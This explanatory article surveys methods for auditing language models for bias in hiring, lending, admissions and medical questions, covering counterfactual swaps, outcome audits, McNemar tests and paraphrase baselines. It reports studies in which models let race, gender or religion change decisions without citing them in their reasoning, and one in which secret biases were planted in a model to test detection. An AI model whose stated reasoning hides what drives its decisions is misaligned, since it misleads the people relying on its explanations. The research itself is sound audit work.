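Souani and colleagues call these reports false positives, by which they mean only that the text failed the grammar check. Nobody judged whether broken sentences caused the changed decisions, and there are reasons to doubt that they caused most of them. Discarded texts averaged 73.4% on Grammarly's automatic grammar score, against 78.4% for their originals, so they were worse but still far from unintelligible. The discarded texts also made up a larger share of all texts than of the changed decisions. If the proportions in the legal documents resemble those overall, a discarded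 text was less likely to change a decision than one that passed.

The check also accepts edits that change the meaning but leave the grammar intact. In a review of Disney's *The Aristocats*, the tool replaced "people" with "non-masculine people" and "cute" with "manly", so the reviewer called the film "so funny and manly". GPT-3.5 changed its verdict from positive to negative. Souani and colleagues count this as a hidden bias because neither replacement changed the verdict on its own. But calling a cartoon manly instead of cute expresses a different and unusual opinion of it.

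Their main finding is that 14.61% of the texts that passed the check changed a model's output, and that in 16.62% of those cases neither change altered the output on its own. Audits that change one attribute at a time would miss these combinations. The figures are flip rates, so they do not show which group the changes favoured. Some of the combinations may also be no more meaningful than the manly cartoon.

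### Gender without a name

Even a perfect name swap leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged, and the rest may contain proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected attribute without stating it. Membership of a women's softball team is an obvious proxy for sex, but word choice can be a less obvious one, as the November 2026 study shows.

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, grew out of a plan that Elass and colleagues at Bocconi University in Milan registered before running the experiments, in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024). Six language models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026),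 the researchers assigned the applicant's gender at random in the prompt. Language models then scored the résumés and recommended salaries.

The researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier on the remaining text. It identified the assigned gender 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common genders. According to Antipov, the models wrote more often about women's friendliness, helpfulness to colleagues and willingness to take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion.

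The 81% applies to résumés written by models that had been told the gender, so it does not show how easily someone could guess the sex of a real applicant who wrote their own. Nor does a classifier's success prove that a screening model uses the same clues. For that, the researchers had to separate the effect of the wording from that of the stated gender. Write S(g, w) for the average score of a résumé that states gender g and has wording written for gender w. The gap between women and men is then

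S(woman, woman) − S(man, man) = [S(woman, woman) − S(man, woman)] + [S(man, woman) − S(man, man)].

The first bracket changes only the stated gender, as a name swap does, and the second changes only the wording. If S(woman, woman) were 70, S(man, woman) were 71 and S(man, man) were 73, women would score 3 points lower than men. Swapping the names on the women's résumés would raise their scores by 1 point, and the wording would account for the other 2. In the study, both the stated gender and the wording affected the scores.

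When a language model writes the counterfactual inputs for an audit, it may change more than the applicant's gender. If told to turn a male applicant into a female one, it may also describe her as more helpful and friendly. The auditor would then measure the effect of both changes and attribute it to gender alone. Replacing only the name and pronouns avoids this problem, and starting from a detailed résumé also helps to some extent. When the researchers gave the models full information about education and experience, the differences in wording shrank, though the bias in scoring remained.

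### Gaps that cancel out

Men and women received almost the same average scores across all 98 occupations. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same margin in occupations where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated first round of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass.

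Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that an AI system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. He also thinks that gaps cancelling out across occupations explain why earlier studies disagreed about the direction of the bias, but this probably explains only some of the disagreement. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test of 22 models across 70 professions in which nearly every model favoured women overall, so the gaps in that test did not cancel out. Differences in the models, the instructions or how gender was signalled may account for the rest.

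When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. An auditor who looked only at the average score would have missed both this pay gap and the gaps that ran in opposite directions in different occupations.

Telling the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, but telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, whatever the occupation. The classifier's 81% suggests that hiding gender from the screening model would have a limited effect. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* recommends masking demographic details but says the results for each group still need monitoring.

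### Auditing outcomes instead of inputs

An outcome audit, by contrast, compares the success rates of different groups in decisions a system made about real people, without changing any inputs.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, did such an audit on almost 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games made by the company pymetrics to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. Without using résumés, the model then recommended applicants whose play resembled that of the employees. Employers usually rejected the others.

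As a rule of thumb, American regulators divide a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact if the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as under the regulations for a single employer. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants, after a correction for the number of positions tested. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group in each of these positions, about 40,800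 more of their applications would have gone forward.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the difference with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 60% of Black applicants for the warehouse and 30% for finance, and 50% of white applicants for both. If each group sends half its applications to each job, the overall rates are 45% and 50%, so the combined ratio is again 0.90, even though the ratio for finance is 0.60. City guidance on New York's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, still describes an audit that pools a vendor's data from several employers.

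A name swap could not have revealed any of this, because the pymetrics models never received names. An auditor could edit the game results instead, but would first have to decide which part of someone's reaction times to attribute to their race. This is the difficulty Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised, and here the auditor has no convenient signal, such as a name, to get around it.

The outcome audit cannot identify the cause of the gap. The groups may have played the games differently, or employers may have supplied mostly white current employees as the examples to imitate. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the scores predict performance at work, which affects whether an employer can justify the gap. They also relied on applicants to report their race, and about 62% did not report one of the four groups studied. Some affected positions therefore had too little data to count.

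A paired test needs no demographic records and can find a cause before a system has rejected anyone. It can also detect effects that the 0.8 rule ignores. A gap of 4.8 percentage points, like the one in the simulated hiring round, brings the ratio below 0.8 only if fewer than 24% of men pass. The two audits also fit different legal claims. *JobFair* (2024) ties hiring bias to disparate treatment, in which someone fares worse because of their gender. A decision that changes after a name swap is direct evidence of such treatment. Adverse impact concerns a practice that is the same for everyone but excludes one group more often. A screening model that ignores names but penalises career breaks could pass a paired name test and still fail the 0.8 rule. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, a model that marks down women's names could meet the 0.8 rule despite failing the paired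 test.

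## Finding the factors a model does not mention in hiring, loans and admissions

In the résumé audits described so far, someone chose in advance to test race or gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (ICML 2026), Arcuschin and colleagues let a language model choose what to test, and reported only the factors that the audited model did not mention.

The pipeline was applied to three yes-or-no tasks: whether to interview a candidate for a software job at Meta (1,336 résumés from an earlier hiring study by Karvonen and Marks), whether to approve a loan (2,500 invented applications) and whether to admit a student to a selective university (1,500 invented applications). Seven models, all from 2025, wrote out their reasoning before deciding: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

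### Proposing the features

Software converts each application into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, groups similar applications into ten clusters, and picks three from each so that the sample covers different kinds of applicant. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications and proposes features that might influence a decision. For each feature, it writes one edit that strengthens the feature, one that weakens it, and a short instruction for checking whether a model's reasoning mentions it. The o3 model is not given the audited model's decisions, so it can't pick a feature because of a chance pattern in them.

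Across the three tasks, o3 proposed 647 features, and removing near-duplicates left 556. Several of these still overlapped. In hiring, the final results included six versions of gender. Some changed pronouns, some changed first names, and some changed job titles ("male Director of Information Technology").

### Writing the pairs and discarding bad ones

GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each application twice, once to strengthen the feature and once to weaken it. If it also tidies every text it rewrites, it tidies both versions, which distorts the comparison less than comparing a tidied text with the untouched original. In one résumé, Allison Kelly (She/her) became Allen Kelly (He/him) in the male version and kept her name in the female version, and nothing else changed.

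Many features do not allow such a clean edit. A judge model, GPT-5.2, rated up to 100 pairs per feature from 1 (not a valid comparison) to 5 (only the target attribute changed). A feature was kept if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5. This step removed 42% of the features and affected hiring most, with 167 of 257 rejected. To make a résumé longer, the rewriter invented extra responsibilities and achievements. To vary the prestige of a candidate's university, it gave one version a bachelor's degree from Harvard and the other a two-year degree from a community college. To make a candidate look older, it added early jobs going back twenty years, which also added experience. None of the age pairs got an acceptable rating, so this test was never run, and the hiring results are not evidence for or against age discrimination.

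One of the researchers rated 75 pairs on the same scale and came within one point of GPT-5.2 in 80% of cases. This is a loose measure of agreement, because one point, between a 3 and a 4, can decide whether a pair is acceptable. The researchers also told GPT-5.2 to object only to changes completely unrelated to the feature, so it would probably accept a name that signals class as well as race.

### Filtering out what the model mentions

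Before testing a feature, Arcuschin and colleagues collect the audited model's decisions on the original applications. GPT-5-mini then checks whether the reasoning in each response cites the feature as a reason for the decision. If more than 30% of the responses cite it, the researchers drop the feature. After the audited model has decided the counterfactual pairs, they apply the same limit again, but only to the pairs where the two decisions differ.

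This step removes some of the largest effects. Placing a candidate's address in the employer's city rather than a distant country raised acceptance by 20 percentage points, but the reasoning always cited location. In the loan task, the pipeline started with 152 features for Claude Sonnet 4. The first check removed 68 and the second removed 59. Another 22 had no significant effect. The remaining three became reported findings, two about race or ethnicity and one about religion.

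An "unmentioned" factor in this study is therefore one that the model seldom mentions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the discordant pairs behind the religion result. The example pair for QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers is an odd choice, because the model's reasoning for accepting the candidate lists bilingualism as a strength.

### McNemar's test on the religion result

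Features that pass both filters go on to McNemar's test. For the religion result, Arcuschin and colleagues give the number of pairs (2,500), the net effect (3.7 points) and the probability of a split this uneven by chance (about 9 in 10 million), but not the split itself. The following counts are a reconstruction that fits those figures.

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 approved only the minority-religion version in 224 pairs and only the majority-religion version in 131. The net effect is (224 − 131)/2,500, or 3.7 points, and the flip rate is 355/2,500, or 14.2%. If religion made no difference, the gap between the two counts would average zero, with a standard deviation of √355, about 18.8. The actual gap is 93, almost five standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is the square of that ratio:

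(b − c)² / (b + c) = 93² / 355 = 24.4,

where b and c are the two discordant counts. A value above 3.84 has a probability below 5% if the feature has no effect. A value of 24.4 has a probability of about 8 in 10 million, close to the published figure.

The test has several versions, and the choice between them matters when the result is near the threshold. For the invented audit with a 60 to 40 split, the exact version, which uses coin-toss probabilities, gives 5.7%. The formula above gives a statistic of 4.0 and a probability of 4.6%, which is below the 5% threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and found the exact one too cautious. They favour the formula or a compromise called the mid-p test, which also gives 4.6% here. With a split as uneven as 224 to 131, every version leads to the same conclusion.

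In a larger name-swap audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) showed 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in a name typical of white or Black Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443, which gives a statistic of about 186 for the imbalance between the two counts. For OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, from 2025, the counts were 1,382 and 1,421. The name, or something about its spelling, changed that model's decision in almost 12% of pairs, but the statistic is only 0.5 because the changes favored each group about equally often.

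### Testing many features and looking more than once

An auditor who tests enough features will find some apparent effects by chance. In the loan task, 84 features were left for Claude Sonnet 4 after the first filter. If none of them had any effect, a 5% threshold would produce about four false positives on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/84, or about 0.0006. This corresponds to a McNemar statistic of 11.8, which the religion result easily exceeds. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 84 features below 5%. Arcuschin and colleagues applied it separately to each of the 21 combinations of model and task, so about one combination could be expected to contain a false alarm, which is not a serious worry given 52 reported effects in total.

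Correcting for the number of models tested can change conclusions when effects are small. Gao and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each favoured Black-sounding names by about 0.4 points, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.041. Each result is significant if an auditor tests only that model, but neither is significant after correction for 14 models.

A second source of false alarms is checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one. Testing every feature on every application would be expensive, so the researchers began with 200 applications and roughly doubled the number at each stage. To limit false alarms from the repeated checks, they used the O'Brien-Fleming rule, which requires much stronger evidence early on. The threshold at each stage is z/√t standard deviations, where t is the share of the available applications used so far and z is the threshold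 at the end. With 84 features, z is 3.43. After 200 of 2,500 loan applications, the gap would have to exceed 12 standard deviations, which is practically impossible. After 1,490 applications, it would have to exceed 4.4. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for applicants described as belonging to an ethnic minority passed at that stage, with a net effect of 6.0 points.

The researchers also stopped testing a feature when its chance of reaching significance fell below 1%. They estimate that the two stopping rules cut the cost from about $7,500 to $5,000, or roughly $97 per reported effect.

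### What the seven models relied on

The table gives the number of models with at least one reported effect, and the range of net effects in percentage points.

| Task | Favouring women | Favouring racial or ethnic minorities | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 | Spanish ability: 1 model, 4.0 |
| Loans | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 | English proficiency: 3 models, 2.1 to 4.8; formal tone: 2 models, 3.3 to 4.4; minority religion: 1 model, 3.7 |
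| Admissions | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 | None |

Every reported gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues count 22 gender effects in six of the models. That count overstates the evidence because it includes several overlapping versions of the gender factor tested on the same applications; four of the 22 come from Claude Sonnet 4 in hiring. Still, the pattern held for models from several companies and in three tasks.

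The researchers suggest that safety training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, but say they have no direct evidence. Gao and colleagues offer some indirect support. Among their 14 models, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white-sounding names, and every later model either favoured Black-sounding names or showed no clear preference. A change in training could produce that pattern, but so could other differences between old and new models.

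The factors other than race, sex and religion were less consistent. The researchers tested Spanish ability, English proficiency and formal tone on the tasks in which they had not been reported. Formal tone had no significant effect in hiring. English proficiency had a large effect there, 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of responses, so it was hidden in loan decisions but not in hiring.

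The researchers also tested whether Spanish might raise QwQ-32B's acceptance rate simply because it is a language skill. They added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and gave four other models the versions with and without the addition. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect and Mandarin clearly helped in only one model. The researchers interpret this as a sign that Spanish acts partly as a cue to ethnicity. However, none of these effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and QwQ-32B was not among the four models.

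### Grok 4.1 Fast and the factors it mentions

Grok 4.1 Fast had only three reported effects, two of race in hiring and one of gender in loans. It had none in admissions, mainly because it kept mentioning applicants' backgrounds in its reasoning. For example, it wrote that the name of one applicant, Shanice, suggested an underrepresented minority and that this added "diversity value". It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The first filter removed 69 of the 79 admissions features for Grok before any pairs were tested.

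Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok the most transparent of the seven models, but its mentioning more factors only partly explains why so few unmentioned ones were reported for it. Of 30 features reported for at least one other model, 27 were not reported for Grok, 10 because it mentioned them and 17 because no significant effect appeared. The researchers also write that race influences Grok's admissions decisions just as it influences GPT-4.1's, but they have no paired test to support this because the filter had already removed race.

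In the loan task, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's demographics and said they were irrelevant to the decision. Under the study's formal definition, a model that dismisses a feature as "not a factor" has still mentioned it. So if a model wrote that it was ignoring race but let race change its decisions, the study could leave the case out of its results. An auditor would presumably want to catch this case most, and could do so by running the paired test first and reading the reasoning afterwards.

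How transparent a model looks also depends on the method used to check its reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, from cases where a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer. A keyword search found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of language models raised the figure to 82.6%, but Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint served as a reason, put it at 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models for acknowledging hints by the panel's count and seventh by Claude's.

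Arcuschin and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5-mini, by having two of the researchers label 100 responses. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5-mini matched their consensus in 84% of cases. When it didn't, it had usually labeled a factor as mentioned when the researchers had not, so it probably removed some factors that were in fact unmentioned. Changing the 30% limit would make little difference, since most factors were cited either very rarely or more than half the time.

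Some reasoning is hard for any judge to classify. *Value Leakage (2026)* describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 chose between activities and leaned towards those it preferred. Its raw reasoning contained no admission of this bias, but sometimes included a remark that the choice could not be truly random. Such a remark counts as mentioning the bias under some definitions but not others.

### Planted biases and repeated runs

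Nobody knows all the factors behind a real model's decisions, so the researchers planted some. They took 20 features from the loan task and instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour one side or the other of each, either secretly or openly, which made 80 tests. The pipeline should report a secret bias and filter out an open one.

The pipeline gave the right result in 74 of 80 tests (92.5%), covering all 40 open biases and 34 of the 40 secret ones. In the six failures, the planted bias did change decisions, but GPT-5-mini wrongly marked it as mentioned in the reasoning. Whenever the pipeline detected a secret bias, it also identified the direction correctly.

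These tests were easier than the real task in one respect. The hidden instruction told the model to "always" approve applicants on one side and reject those on the other, and it takes few pairs to detect an effect that strong. The results are good evidence that the filters usually work, but weak evidence about whether the pipeline can find a shift of 3 points.

The researchers ran the loan task on Gemma 3 12B five times with different random seeds. A gender effect appeared in all five runs, effects of English proficiency and formal tone in four, and an effect of minority ethnicity in two. No run contradicted another. An auditor can therefore put some trust in the factors that a single run reports, but the model may still use ethnicity even if that run does not list it.

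In another check, they had the rewriter produce three new sets of pairs for each of nine hiring features, again for Gemma 3 12B. The direction of each feature's effect never changed, and its size typically varied by less than a point. The four features the main audit had flagged raised acceptance by 1.6 points on average, while the five it had not flagged, such as willingness to relocate, raised it by 2.0. So an unflagged feature does not necessarily matter less than a flagged one.

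### How large the effects are

Arcuschin and colleagues report that 35 of their 52 effects, or 67%, have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. The intervals for the other 17 include zero, which seems to suggest that those effects may not be real, even though all 52 had passed a much stricter significance test.

The discrepancy comes largely from the kind of interval. The researchers used the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two acceptance rates as if they came from separate groups of applicants. Ordinary differences between applicants then count as noise, although the pairing was meant to remove them. For the religion result, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points. An interval for paired data uses the standard error

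√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

where n is the number of pairs. The reconstructed counts give 0.75 points, and the interval runs from 2.3 to 5.2. Intervals of this kind would probably exclude zero for most of the other 17 effects too, so the 67% is a poor reason to dismiss them.

A better reason to doubt the effect sizes is that the strict thresholds exaggerate them. By the researchers' calculation, a typical run would reliably detect only effects of about 4 to 5 points, so a true effect of 2 points gets into the results mainly when chance has made it look larger. Stopping early at a high value adds to the exaggeration. The researchers describe their effects as lower bounds because the thresholds suppress borderline findings, but that is true only of the number of factors found.

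The larger name-swap audit also found smaller effects than the pipeline. In hiring, the pipeline put Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for women at 2.9 points. Gao and colleagues tested 48,048 pairs and measured 0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. For Grok 4.1 Fast and Black-sounding names, the pipeline's estimate was about 3 points and theirs was 0.4. The two studies used different jobs and candidate profiles, and Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word answer without reasoning. The lack of reasoning probably doesn't explain their smaller effects, because Karvonen and Marks found that written reasoning makes such effects smaller. I suspect selection explains part of the gap and the different applications explain the rest.

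### Applicants who could hardly exist

Some of the applicants in these pairs are implausible. One loan applicant, Andre Thompson, is a 55-year-old janitor who earns $156,564 a year and wants to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application listed him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, describing the income as suspicious and raising the possibility of fraud. It approved the loan when he was listed as African American, and described the same income as strong.

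Both versions contain the same strange income, so the unequal treatment is real. But the pair measures how race affects Claude's reaction to a suspicious application. If a large part of the 6.0-point ethnicity effect comes from applications like this one, the effect could be much smaller among real borrowers, whose jobs and incomes usually fit together. It could also be larger if Claude rejects most of the odd applications whatever the applicant's ethnicity.

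The rewriter also introduces oddities. It changed "Neil" to "Neila" and put the word "male" in front of a job title, which few people would do on a résumé. A model may react to the strangeness as well as to the gender. GPT-5.2 flagged some contradictions, such as a student with a 3.1 grade average who claimed to be second in the class. But its scale measured whether a pair isolated the feature, and a pair can do that perfectly even when the applicant is unrealistic. The pipeline also lacks a paraphrase baseline, so it can't separate a reaction to gender from a reaction to the rewording.

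### What the proposing model leaves out

The pipeline is meant to find factors that no one thought to look for, but it has had modest success. Gender, race, ethnicity and religion account for 46 of the 52 reported effects. Arcuschin and colleagues present the gender and race results as an automatic rediscovery of what Karvonen and Marks had found by hand. But they had prompted o3 to pay special attention to factors that should not affect the outcome and gave protected attributes as an example, so it is no surprise that o3 proposed gender. The evidence that gender mattered comes from the paired tests.

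The other six effects, involving Spanish, English and tone, are better evidence of discovery, because an audit restricted to protected attributes would have missed them. However, an attentive reader of 30 applications might notice them too. o3 would probably never propose a cue that is rare in the applications or looks meaningless to a reader, such as the order of the fields on a form. The planted-bias tests do not address this weakness, because the researchers took the planted features from the list o3 had already written. Auditors can add their own candidates to that list, and someone who knows how a lender's forms have changed might contribute some that o3 would not.

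### When an effect is a wrong

The method identifies which factors change a decision, but people have to judge whether they should. English proficiency is a difficult case. To vary it, the rewriter produced two versions of a loan application with identical financial details, one full of grammatical errors and the other flawless. A lender might argue that a careless application is evidence about the borrower, but a preference for flawless English would also count against immigrants who manage their money well.

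Race and sex are simpler, because a preference in either direction treats equally qualified people differently. Gao and colleagues say that neither the older preference for white-sounding names nor its reversal is desirable. But an audit of one decision can still give the wrong idea of whom a model disadvantages.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by between 1.0% and 2.8% on average. Part of the gap came from wording, because the male versions contained adjectives such as "decisive" while the female versions contained ones such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models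 acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

GPT-4o-mini, one of the five models, estimated $899 more on average for the male version when it acted as an ordinary recruiter. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the same model advanced women to a phone interview 1.85 percentage points more often than men. An employer that used it for both decisions might interview women slightly more often but offer them slightly lower pay.

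## Testing a gender swap against a paraphrase in medical questions

Arcuschin and colleagues did not measure how often their models would change a decision if the input were reworded without changing any facts. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested gender swaps against such rewordings in medical exam questions.

The researchers used 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Each question describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis, and the researchers left out cases where gender is medically relevant. They made two altered copies of every question. In one, they swapped all the gendered words, such as "he" and "male". In the other, GPT-5.2 paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, changing about as much text as the swap had. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9%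 of the questions after the gender swap (roughly 137 questions) and 14.1% after the paraphrase (roughly 130).

The paraphrase results suggest that almost any edit of that size would have changed about as many answers as the gender swap did. An auditor who ran only the swap might have reported that the patient's gender decides one diagnosis in seven. A model with 70 billion parameters changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.038), so the swap may have had some effect of its own on this model, but the difference would not be significant after correcting for the experiment's four tests.

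Researchers still publish raw rates of changed answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) compares six models' answers to 150 MedQA questions with and without an opening phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". Of 5,400 answers, 20.3% changed. But the phrase often adds an age as well as a race and a sex, and in one case it preceded a question about interpreting a study's statistics. Without a neutral phrase for comparison, such as "A patient presents with", nobody can tell how much of the 20.3% comes from race and sex.

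### Why even a one-word edit is a compound treatment

To change a patient's gender in a medical question, an auditor has to change the wording. Replacing "male" with "female" changes the question's meaning, but it also introduces a word that has a different frequency, tends to appear near different words, and sometimes has a different number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). The model may react to any of these changes. Statisticians call this a compound treatment because it combines the variable of interest with the particular means of changing it. Medicine has the same problem with questions like "What does losing weight do for your health?", because a diet and an operation can remove the same ten kilos but affect health differently.

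Treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption that the means make no difference. Write M(g, v) for the model's answer when the text conveys gender g through wording v, which might be "a 28-year-old woman", "28F" or only the pronoun "she". The assumption requires

M(g, v) = M(g, v′)

for any two wordings v and v′ of the same gender. If it fails, "the effect of gender" is not a single number, because each choice of wording has its own effect. Defenders of paired résumés concede something similar when they say that their tests measure the response to a signal of race.

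An auditor can define the edit so narrowly that only one version exists, such as "replacing M with F after the patient's age", but this precisely answers a question few people care about. An auditor can also repeat the test with many wordings to see whether the result holds, as Arcuschin and colleagues did more or less by accident with their six overlapping versions of gender in hiring. Yang and colleagues instead average the effect over whatever wordings the edit produces and test whether that average exceeds the effect of a harmless edit of the same size.

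### Matching the size of the edit

The size of the paraphrase matters because models change their answers more often after larger paraphrases. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, descriptions of patients and asked whether each could manage at home. The model changed its answer in 6% of cases when GPT-5.2 had paraphrased 5% of a description's tokens, and in 14% when it had paraphrased 60%. A gender swap may alter only a word or two, so it would look harmless compared with a paraphrase of the whole text.

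The researchers therefore measure the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes in each text and ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that share. GPT-5.2 gets up to 50 attempts and is told after each one what share of tokens it changed. If no attempt is close enough, the researchers keep the closest one that does not exceed the target. One of the texts is a 58-token Reddit post by a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, and so does the matched paraphrase, which turns "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

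A simpler baseline adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the start of the text, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." This leaves the rest of the text intact and needs no second model. But the added sentence always has the same length, so it is too small a change to compare with an edit that rewrites half the description.

### Measuring shifts that leave the answer unchanged

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 before an edit and 0.85 after it. The probability of "no" has tripled, but a flip rate based on the likelier answer records no change because "yes" is still likelier. A drop from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a flip, even though the probability has changed by only 0.04.

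Yang and colleagues recommend the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the probabilities directly. Let P be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before the edit, Q its probabilities afterwards, and A the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖A) + ½ KL(Q‖A), where KL(P‖A) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/A(k)]

and the sum runs over the answers k. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. JSD is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. In the example P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and A is (0.90, 0.10). The two KL terms are 0.024 and 0.018, so the JSD is 0.021. The shift from 0.52 to 0.48 has a JSD of only 0.001.

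For each question, the researchers then subtract one divergence from the other:

Δ = JSD(original, gender swap) − JSD(original, paraphrase).

A paired t-test shows whether the average Δ is reliably above zero. The model reacts to any edit on some close-call questions, and the subtraction keeps these from dominating the comparison. A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so the researchers use a bootstrap instead. They resample the questions 1,000 times, keeping each question's two results together, and count how often the swap's flip rate fails to exceed the paraphrase's.

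An auditor needs the model's answer probabilities to calculate a JSD, and companies do not provide them for models such as Claude. The measure also does not extend to free-form answers. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe this as a serious gap, because multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests miss any difference that appears only in open-ended responses, the kind most users get.

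### Positive and negative controls

A test this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues tried it on an edit that should change the answer. They swapped the gender in 100 patient descriptions and asked, "Is this patient male?" Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 87% of cases and the 70B version in 96%, while the matched paraphrases changed almost none. As a negative control, they made each patient one year older and asked the same question. Only one of the five measures was significant at the 5% level for the smaller model (p = 0.046), and none was for the larger one.

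Both controls are easy cases, and auditors mostly look for effects between these extremes, so the researchers also ran simulations that added artificial shifts of known size to the models' real outputs. JSD reliably detected moderate shifts, which flip rates mostly missed. With no shift added, the tests had a false alarm rate of 4.3%, close to the intended 5%.

### MedPerturb with a baseline

The method's main trial used *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which had reported that gender and style sway models more than people. Its 100 original cases came from summaries of cancer patients and from Reddit health posts. Llama-3-8B rewrote each case in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "kind of" and "maybe", and adding colourful ones such as "wow" and "really". Language models and medical students then decided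 whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a resource such as a test or referral. The students' decisions on the original and rewritten cases matched more closely than the models' did.

Yang and colleagues repeated the model half of this study with two Llama 3.1 models and added matched paraphrases. They compared four rewrites with paraphrases on three questions in each model, using five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Five were significant after correction, all for colourful language in the smaller model. Colourful language changed that model's advice on managing at home more often than a paraphrase did, by 17 percentage points. Neither gender edit had an effect distinguishable from a paraphrase's in either model.

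Counting 120 tests makes the search look more thorough than it was, because the five measures describe the same answers. Two of the 24 comparisons were significant. Some of the tests also had almost no chance of detecting an effect. The smaller model recommended a medical test or referral in 99 of the 100 original cases, and in the simulations two of the five measures never detected an effect when answers were that lopsided.

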